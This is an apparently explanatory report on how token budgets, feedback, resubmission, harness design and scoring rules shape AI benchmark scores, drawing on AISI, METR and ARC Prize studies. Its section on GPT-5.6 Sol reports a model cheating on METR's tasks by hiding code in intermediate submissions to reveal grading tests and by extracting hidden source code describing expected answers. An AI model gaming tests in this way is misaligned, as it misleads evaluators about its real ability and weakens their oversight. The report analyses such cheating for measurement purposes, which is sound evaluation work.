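McFadyen and colleagues don't define the ± figures, which are probably the spread between models. For FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread is nearly as large as the gain, so some models benefited a lot and others hardly at all. The FrontierMath sample also has only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems. The newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training.

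The study describes both software benchmarks as having little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. That fits SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on TerminalBench is small mainly because the study raised the budget by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rose almost as much on TerminalBench as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a much larger figure for software, an increase in performance of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The main difference between the two studies is the starting budget. Published TerminalBench tests allow the equivalent of 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, and SWE-Bench Pro tests allow 0.5 million to 16 million. AISI starts near the bottom of these ranges and McFadyen and colleagues start at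 the top, so both results can be right.

AISI also doesn't say whether its 25% is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points. It is probably relative. AISI reports a rise of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 million and 5 million tokens, but the average gain from 64,000 to 5 million was only 11.9 points, and a cumulative curve can't rise more over part of a range than over the whole. The two software scores averaged about 66% at their caps, so a relative rise of 25% to that level would be a gain of about 13 points, from about 53%.

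Whether curves levelled off varied by benchmark and model. On the capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models AISI had tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models levelled off before the cap when they got no feedback, but none did so within the usual 64,000 tokens.

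HealthBench is the clearest case where more compute didn't help. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and newer models scored hardly better than older ones. A good answer may depend mostly on medical knowledge that a model either has or lacks. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the grading may not distinguish good answers from better ones, or that their harness may not suit the task. The result fits AISI's point about weak feedback, since a model giving health advice has nothing to run or test.

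### What newer models do better

Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues compared models task by task on reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

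The table converts their estimates into the change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. It leaves out The Last Ones, which is a single task.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens to solve a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | −32% (not significant) |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
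| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | +7% (not significant) |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | +0.9 (not significant) | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five, while efficiency improved clearly on only four. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from greater reach and reliability. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking challenges, both improved most on the harder tasks, where a small budget is most likely to cut an attempt short.

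But percentage points and token counts have no common scale, so the comparison is about how consistent the gains were. A 75% cut in tokens is a large change for anyone paying for a hacking attempt. The comparison also depends partly on which tasks each model can solve, because newer models solve harder tasks that take more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 27 hacking challenges that all ten models could solve. The newest model still needed about 60% fewer output tokens than the oldest.

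Reach and reliability also overlap, because a model that becomes more reliable at a task it could already sometimes do will often appear to have extended its reach. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a task has an 8% chance of solving it at least twice in five attempts. At a success rate of 50%, the chance is 81%. The overlap matters for safety tests because an attacker who can easily retry might already have got the result from the older model.

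Progress was also less even than the averages suggest. AISI says newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, and plans to publish the analysis separately.

### Resubmission and feedback

Part of the improvement came from letting the models answer more than once per attempt. The table shows how much the share of solved attempts rose between the first answer and the last, counting an attempt as solved once any answer was right. For HealthBench, an answer counts as right if it scores at least 0.38, the median score.

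| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

These gains show that a token budget alone doesn't describe a test well. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points, but a model could already have submitted several answers within 16 million. Published tests that state a submission limit generally allow one answer. A tester who kept that limit and raised only the token budget would miss most of the improvement.

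Feedback made by far the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. The models' first answers were right about 24% of the time. Further answers raised the share of solved attempts to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. Without feedback, models usually settled on one answer and repeated it until the attempt ended. Models that were told they were wrong kept trying other answers, and they needed 13 submissions to get 90% of the gain. Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success on only one other benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

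Counting the best of many submissions can reward guessing. If a question has 20 plausible answers, a model that guesses at random and never repeats a rejected answer has a 65% chance of finding the right one within 13 submissions. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam to prevent this, but a model can guess in the same way when the answer is a small whole number. Their requirement that a model solve a task in two separate attempts doesn't rule out guessing either, because each attempt can include many submissions.

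To address this kind of concern, McFadyen and colleagues rescored the attempts made without feedback, once by the first submission alone and once by the last. Scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The researchers report these results in a footnote without figures, but the table above shows the drop for first submissions, which ranged from 5.3 points on FrontierMath to 12.7 on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. They also report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models found right answers and kept them. That can only apply to last submissions, since first submissions scored 12.7 points lower.

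The rescoring answers the objection well for SWE-Bench Pro, where the model's final answer is as good as its best one, but less well for HealthBench. It doesn't cover the attempts with feedback, including those behind the 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where a real check exists, such as running code or verifying a proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning.

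Users without an answer key could have another model choose among the answers. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that this could recover much of the lost score on some benchmarks. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recommends separately reporting whether a right answer is among the candidates and how often the complete system, including its method of choosing, gives the right answer.

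### One long attempt or ten shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared serial and parallel use of a fixed budget. They used the recorded attempts to calculate how often at least one of k attempts would have succeeded if each had received 1/k of the budget. For example, they compared one TerminalBench attempt of 10 million tokens with ten attempts of 1 million each.

With the full cap available, ten shorter attempts scored higher on average than one long attempt on every benchmark. The advantage was large on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, at 28.3 points on HealthBench and 18.9 on Humanity's Last Exam. It was 6.3 points on TerminalBench and 2.8 on both SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath. Because there were only 12 FrontierMath problems, 2.8 points there is a third of a problem.

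The total budget at which ten attempts overtook one also varied widely, from about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench to between 23 million and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. It was about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, between 5 million and 10 million on TerminalBench, and between 9 million and 10 million on FrontierMath. A model can answer a question from scratch in a few thousand tokens, but it may need hundreds of thousands just to become familiar with a large program. Splitting a small budget ten ways on such a task leaves every attempt too short to finish.

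Newer models gained less from separate attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones, and so did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. A tester who always splits the budget across several attempts could therefore understate capabilities, especially those of the newest models.

The HealthBench result needs more caution because the grader was GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model. McFadyen and colleagues compared its scores with those of two stronger models that agreed with each other, and found them more than 0.2 too high on 17% of answers and more than 0.2 too low on 18%. Only the best of ten attempts counts here, so an error upwards can turn a failure into a success, while an error downwards usually makes no difference. The errors would therefore cancel out in an average score, but not here, as McFadyen and colleagues argue they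 do. If ten bad answers each had an independent 17% chance of a score inflated enough to pass, at least one would pass 84% of the time. The real effect is smaller because the errors tended to cluster on the same tasks, but grading noise may well account for part of the 28 points.

Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem. GPT-4o-mini accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 12% of the right ones, so the published scores are, if anything, slightly low.

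Long attempts do less well on tasks where solutions vary in quality rather than being right or wrong. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rated solutions to open-ended tasks with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Agents improved quickly at first and then slowed down, until independent samples gave better results for the same number of tokens. The records of human contestants showed no such slowdown. On these tasks, an agent's slowdown is a useful guide to when to start a fresh session.

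### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A cumulative success curve can never fall, because an attempt counts as solved once the model has given a right answer, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. The method therefore cannot detect harm from extra compute, and researchers have had to look for it in other ways.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one task, the model is told that it has two fruits, such as an apple and an orange, then given several irrelevant statements about probability and asked how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it was told to reason for longer. When the irrelevant material was computer code instead, its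 accuracy fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less, and with the computer code it improved with longer reasoning.

The largest effect appeared when Gema and colleagues let DeepSeek R1 choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distracting statements in the prompt, accuracy was 70% for the shortest answers and 30% for the longest. R1 showed no such drop when instructions set the length. It may have written more when it was already confused, in which case the extra length did not cause the errors.

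The harm also depended heavily on the task. In the same study, models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks when they reasoned for longer. On a grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led several models to rely on misleading clues, but including a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. All the models in the study came out before GPT-5.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, found more widespread harm, mainly in open models that reason about images and text. They interrupted each model after every reasoning step and forced it to answer. Many models had the right answer early, sometimes before any reasoning, and later gave a wrong one. Stopping each model at its first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average. Ordinary early stopping saved tokens but didn't prevent these reversals.

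That 10% is an upper limit that nobody could reach in practice, because finding the right moment to stop requires the answer key. Like counting the best of many submissions, it also gives credit to a model whose guess changes at every step if any guess happens to be right. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, yet reversals were about twice as common on open questions (24% compared with 11%). This is some evidence against pure luck, although the open questions may have been harder.

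*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) tested more directly the effect of continuing. The researchers selected 379 points at which a small model with 1.5 billion parameters had the right answer to a maths problem, and they made the selection without looking at how the attempt ended. They then let the model continue four times from each point. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 5.2. At 348 of the 379 points, the model kept the right answer all four times. Most of the losses came from a few problems.

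They also explain why many published charts show accuracy falling as reasoning gets longer. These charts often include only the attempts still running at each length. Suppose four attempts are running and three currently have the right answer, for an accuracy of 75%. If two of those three finish, only one of the two still running is right, so accuracy drops to 50% even though no answer has changed. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished attempts fell by 8.3 points between about 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. Accuracy among the attempts that kept going rose by 8.5 points, but the loss of finished attempts, which were mostly right, lowered the average by 16.8 points. The cumulative curves of McFadyen and colleagues avoid this distortion because they keep finished attempts in the average.

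Another of their experiments casts doubt on using forced answers to measure what a model has lost. At 90 points where the small model had the right answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a one-sentence false correction, with a wrong answer, into its reasoning. When they forced the model to answer immediately, it was right only 32% of the time. When they let it continue, it was right 94% of the time, almost the same as without the false correction. Some of the reversals that Caldarella and colleagues recorded might also have been temporary, but the ones they counted as harmful lasted to the end of an attempt.

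Even a perfect rule for when to stop would have added only 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter version. Zhou and colleagues also found that answers improved while the curves fell, in six small open models and on two maths benchmarks. Their longest budget was 16,384 tokens, about a three-hundredth of the smallest cap that McFadyen and colleagues used. Beyond 4,096 tokens in that test, the attempts still running improved by an estimated 7.9 points, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 21.8.

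## METR's software tasks: budgets compared with human time and cost

METR times skilled people on the same software tasks it gives to AI agents, so an agent's inference budget can be compared with the hours a person would need and the wages for those hours.

### From success rates to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes how METR calculates a time horizon. METR collected 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. In one task of just under an hour, the agent writes a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it tries to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful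 attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would.

Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

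For example, in November 2025 METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval: 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes. These two horizons imply a β of about 0.82, so the curve predicts 29% success on eight-hour tasks.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still solve some of them every time and others never. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

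The human times also come from people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on problems from METR's own code. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new contractor than by an experienced employee.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. Only five of those 31 have measured human times, and the other 26 have estimates. The new suite raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was estimated at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

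### Token limits and the search for a plateau

METR gave Opus 4.5 up to 8 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5 up to 16 million and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million. METR set the highest limit partly because OpenAI's interface made METR's harness use more tokens for each action, so a higher limit did not necessarily allow the model to do more work.

To check whether a token cap is limiting a model's performance, METR recalculates the model's time horizon at smaller budgets and looks for a plateau. It counts every attempt still unfinished at the smaller budget as a failure. The curve sometimes jumps at the end because METR reminds models to submit their work when they are about to run out of tokens. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used its budget productively, but the gains beyond 5 million tokens were modest.

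McFadyen and colleagues cite a METR test from February as an example of weak or absent gains from extra compute. Nikola Jurkovic of METR (2026) ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding tools that the models' developers sell, and compared the results with those from METR's own harnesses. Neither tool was clearly better than METR's harnesses. When Jurkovic repeatedly resampled the data to see how much the comparison depended on chance, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%.

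The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so Jurkovic ran the test again with 32 million, and the preliminary horizon barely changed. This is METR's most direct evidence that a larger budget may add little on software tasks, and it contrasts with AISI's large gains on hacking tasks. But the test covered only one model, from November 2025, in one harness, and AISI found that newer models gain more.

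Extra tokens also can't help an agent that has already submitted its work. In one attempt, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of its plan, found that its solution wasn't very good and submitted it anyway. Jurkovic thinks prompts encouraging agents not to give up early could moderately improve results. Allowing repeated submissions, as McFadyen and colleagues did, is another way to get around early stopping.

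Joel Becker, also of METR, is more optimistic about large budgets. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, he and a colleague recall METR's early results on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The researchers expected performance to level off as they took more samples, but it kept rising. A single attempt usually does level off, but agents can often see their scores on these tasks, so a harness could run several attempts in turn and keep the best result. Spending the same tokens on several attempts may therefore improve results even when one long attempt plateaus.

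Becker also argues that many benchmarks give agents far smaller budgets than a person would get. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, agents spend at most a few dollars on tasks that would probably cost hundreds of dollars in human labour. Becker says METR doesn't yet know how far extra tokens can help. They seem to help most with large projects that divide into parts and experiments that reward trying many cheap options.

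### How token needs grow with human time

AISI combined its own results with METR's to estimate how many tokens a task requires. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking challenges, it found the cheapest successful attempt by any model and compared the tokens used with the time a person would need. In both sets, the relationship was roughly a power law,

tokens needed = c × (human time)^a,

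with an exponent a between about 0.7 and 1.0. With an exponent of 1.0, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. With 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

In AISI's examples, a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task uses millions, and a week-long task uses billions. These figures rise faster than the fitted exponent predicts. If a one-minute task used 9,000 tokens, an exponent of 1.0 would give 540,000 tokens for an hour and about 22 million for a 40-hour week. AISI describes the full analysis as forthcoming, so it isn't clear how the examples and the exponent fit together. The general pattern that longer tasks need more tokens is more reliable than either the examples or the exponent.

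The data also have gaps that could affect the exponent. A task that needs more tokens than any tester allowed has no successful attempt and can't appear in the data, which would make the curve look too flat at the long end. But many models solve the short tasks many times, so the success that used the fewest tokens may be unusually lucky. Long tasks have fewer successes to choose from, which would make the curve look too steep.

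The law does show why a fixed cap affects long tasks most. The table assumes, for illustration, that an hour-long task needs 1 million tokens.

| Human time | Tokens needed, exponent 1.0 | Tokens needed, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.25 million | 0.4 million |
| 1 hour | 1 million | 1 million |
| 4 hours | 4 million | 2.6 million |
| 16 hours | 16 million | 7 million |
| 40 hours | 40 million | 13 million |

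A cap of 10 million tokens would rule out tasks longer than 10 hours if the exponent is 1.0, or longer than about 27 hours if it is 0.7. In practice the cap would also affect shorter tasks, because these limits are based on the successful attempt that uses the fewest tokens. If an ordinary success takes three times as many tokens, the cap starts to cut off ordinary successes on tasks of about 3 hours 20 minutes with an exponent of 1.0, or about 5 hours 35 minutes with 0.7.

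A budget cap can have a small effect on a model's average score even when it has a large effect on the model's measured time horizon. Tasks of eight hours or more make up 14% of METR's suite. A cap that made the model fail all of them would lower a simple average by at most 14 percentage points, but it would remove every success on the tasks that distinguish an eight-hour horizon from a sixteen-hour one.

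This may also explain why quadrupling the budget hardly helped Opus 4.5. Under the table's assumption, 8 million tokens would cover the solutions that use the fewest tokens, even for tasks well beyond the model's horizon of about five hours. Tasks would therefore usually become too hard for the model before they required more tokens than that. A model with a much longer horizon would be more likely to reach the same cap.

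### Larger tasks and higher spending relative to people

If longer tasks need more tokens, spending per task will rise as models improve and take on longer tasks, even if the models are no more wasteful. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from a rise in spending relative to what it would cost to have a person do the same task.

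Suppose a person costs $120 an hour and an agent solves one-hour tasks for $6, or 5% of the human cost. A new model that solves ten-hour tasks for $60 spends ten times as much per task, but still only 5% of what a person would cost. Redwood Research regards this as doing larger tasks, and uses the term "inference scaling" only for a rise in the percentage. If the new model needed $600 per task, the percentage would rise to 50%. One more doubling would make the agent as expensive as a person, so gains that depend on raising the percentage can't continue for long without making the agent uneconomic.

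Redwood Research pictures the difference as a frontier showing the longest horizon a model can reach at each budget. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the human frontier is a straight line with a slope of one, because twice the wages pay for twice the working time. A model's frontier starts roughly parallel to this line, then bends towards the horizontal as each further increase in task length costs more than the last. A better model can extend the straight part to longer tasks or gain more from high spending beyond the bend. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from extending the straight part, but its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea.

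Becker's post mentions two ways to set a budget. Testers can run a model until its performance stops improving, or until it has cost as much as a person would. Running the model until it plateaus is the better test of whether a dangerous capability exists, since an attacker who can't hire experts may pay more than an expert's wage. Stopping at the human cost, or at some share of it, shows whether an employer would save money by using the model.

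A budget set as a share of human cost also grows with the time a person would need for the task. At 20% of a $120 hourly wage, an agent would get $24 for a one-hour task and $960 for a forty-hour one. Unlike a fixed token cap, this budget doesn't automatically run out on the longest tasks first. An evaluation that uses it could still miss a capability if the agent costs more than a person doing the same task.

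### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* argued that some of the growth in METR's time horizons came from unsustainable increases in spending. METR couldn't give him the cost of reaching each horizon, because it runs models until it is confident that they have reached a plateau and may spend many times what was needed. Ord instead used a chart from METR's GPT-5 evaluation that shows how each model's horizon rises with cost.

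He divided the cost at each point on a curve by the length of the human task to get an hourly cost. He called the point where this hourly cost is lowest the model's sweet spot. Beyond it, a 1% increase in task length raises the total cost by more than 1%. He placed the start of the plateau where a 1% longer horizon costs 10% more, and acknowledged that this choice was somewhat arbitrary.

| Agent | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
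|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 90-minute tasks | $350 |
| Human engineer | Lowest cost | $120 |

For GPT-5, the cost per task rises from about $10 for 45-minute tasks to $240 for two-hour tasks. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.7 and the cost by almost 25, so each doubling of the horizon multiplies the cost by nearly ten. Redwood Research gives a similar rate, eight times the compute per doubling, as an example of what might happen beyond the bend on tasks that are easy to check.

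Ord found that models with longer horizons had higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the plateau. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and he expects practical uses of agents to lag further and further behind METR's headline trend.

Ord points out several weaknesses in this evidence. The chart includes only a few models, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date. METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of the earlier o1, so these models may be several times cheaper than estimated. A later METR chart that used tokens instead of dollars showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others.

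Redwood Research replies that a higher cost per task tells us little unless the cost has also risen as a share of human cost. Ord's hourly figures measure that share, so the disagreement is about whether the rise he found holds for new models generally. AISI's power law partly supports Redwood Research's view. Its exponent is no more than 1.0, so the solutions that use the fewest tokens need no more tokens per hour of human work on long tasks than on short ones. But newer models may cost more per token, and the lowest token count among all models' successes may understate what a typical attempt uses.

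Comparing the growth rates of time horizons and agents' costs would help show whether agents are becoming more expensive relative to people. If horizons doubled every four months and the agents' cost for a task at the horizon doubled every three, their cost relative to people would double each year. If both doubled every four months, the ratio would stay the same.

The comparison with wages also needs adjusting for agents' failures and employees' experience. An agent fails half the time at its 50% horizon, so o3's $350 per hour comes to about $700 for each hour's worth of successful work. METR's human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who already knows the code might cost much less than the table suggests.

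### The budget at which people become cheaper

In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that puts people and agents on the same scale. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget above which people achieve more for the money than the agent does. A few days later, METR (2026) argued that money is a more natural unit than time for such comparisons.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...*, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each past improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for a 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time was spent on ideas that failed.

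The agents started from a highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000 per attempt on running costs and experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so a budget above a few thousand dollars would have been better spent on people for this task.

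METR considers the human cost estimate very uncertain, and the comparison covers only one project. The agents also worked alone, whereas researchers normally decide when to use an AI tool. People and agents working together could be cheaper than either alone, although METR has previously found that people sometimes do worse with AI help than without it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

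A model's horizon also depends on which attempts the testers accept as successes. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

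| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both use the same model and the same attempts. For comparison, raising the token cap lengthened AISI's estimate of the leading hacking horizon about sevenfold.

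The measured time horizon depends on how cheating is scored. Suppose that, out of 100 attempts at sixteen-hour tasks, a model solves 40 without cheating, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards those attempts. With the β of 0.82 from the earlier example, the horizons are about 10, 26 and 16 hours. The range was much wider for GPT-5.6 Sol because METR has few tasks long enough to show where its success rate falls, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

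None of the three rules shows whether the model could have solved the task honestly. It might have been able to, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't use. Discarding the attempt would be fair if models cheated at random, but they may cheat most when they are stuck. Repeating these attempts with instructions that rule out the shortcut more clearly could provide better evidence than a larger budget, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

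The choice of how to count cheating mattered less for earlier models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found 14 cases of cheating in 385 attempts. Counting them as failures lowered the estimated horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

METR does not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

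As of mid-August 2026, the newest model on METR's public chart was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The chart had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. For models near or beyond that limit, METR can't get a reliable time horizon by raising the token budget unless it also has more long tasks.

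## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses, two scores

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that makes reasoning tests for AI, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same puzzle games with two different harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published when OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026. The run with the higher score cost about $7,000 less, so a larger budget can't explain the difference.

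### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, then complete a series of levels that build on one another. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 25 public games and 110 private ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, which it calls semi-private because they pass through the developers' servers during testing.

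The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, its score for that level is

min(1.15, h / a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that takes five times as many gets 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt at that point to save money. Later levels count for more, and the total is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. That computation appears only in the cost that ARC Prize reports beside the score.

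ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when the benchmark was released in March 2026, scored 0.5% on the semi-private set.

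### What each harness lets the model remember

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface. The model can keep notes it writes in its replies, but the harness discards its private reasoning after each move. According to OpenAI, this made an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, work out the game again at every turn. The version of the harness OpenAI examined in July also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 grids.

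The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a model's developer designed for that model. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning between requests and uses context compaction on long conversations. OpenAI trains its models to work with both features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex.

OpenAI had already tested the two features on GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, the features raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it published no result for either feature alone. ARC Prize's later test of Astra supports the general finding, but it also changed both features together.

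### Higher scores for less money

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
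| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, 62.7% from maximum and 99.9% from high. The Provider Adapter raised the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort, 45.1 at high effort and 80.5 at low effort, and it cost between 34% and 60% less at every setting. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

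Reasoning effort is a poor measure of the total budget here. In both harnesses, the run with maximum effort was the cheapest. A model that reasons more before each move probably makes fewer useless moves, and it has to process the record again for every extra move. The Standard scores mostly fell as spending rose, because runs that went badly took longer.

The table can't show how much reasoning effort matters once the model has a good memory. Provider Adapter scores varied by only 3.2 points, but they were so close to 100% that there was little room for improvement. ARC Prize also uses a single run for each setting. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort, and a single run can't show whether that was chance.

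ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it shows only systems that cost less than that. All twelve Astra runs cost more, and neither document explains the exception. A strict cap would have stopped the run that scored 62.7% when it had spent 38% of its eventual total, and the leaderboard counts unfinished tasks as wrong.

The better run cost about $342 per game, far more than ARC Prize paid its human testers, who received roughly $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed.

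### Comparing models and measuring what they can do

The two models can be compared on the Standard harness, where the semi-private score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which combines the effects of the new model and the new harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by TNW, acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake.

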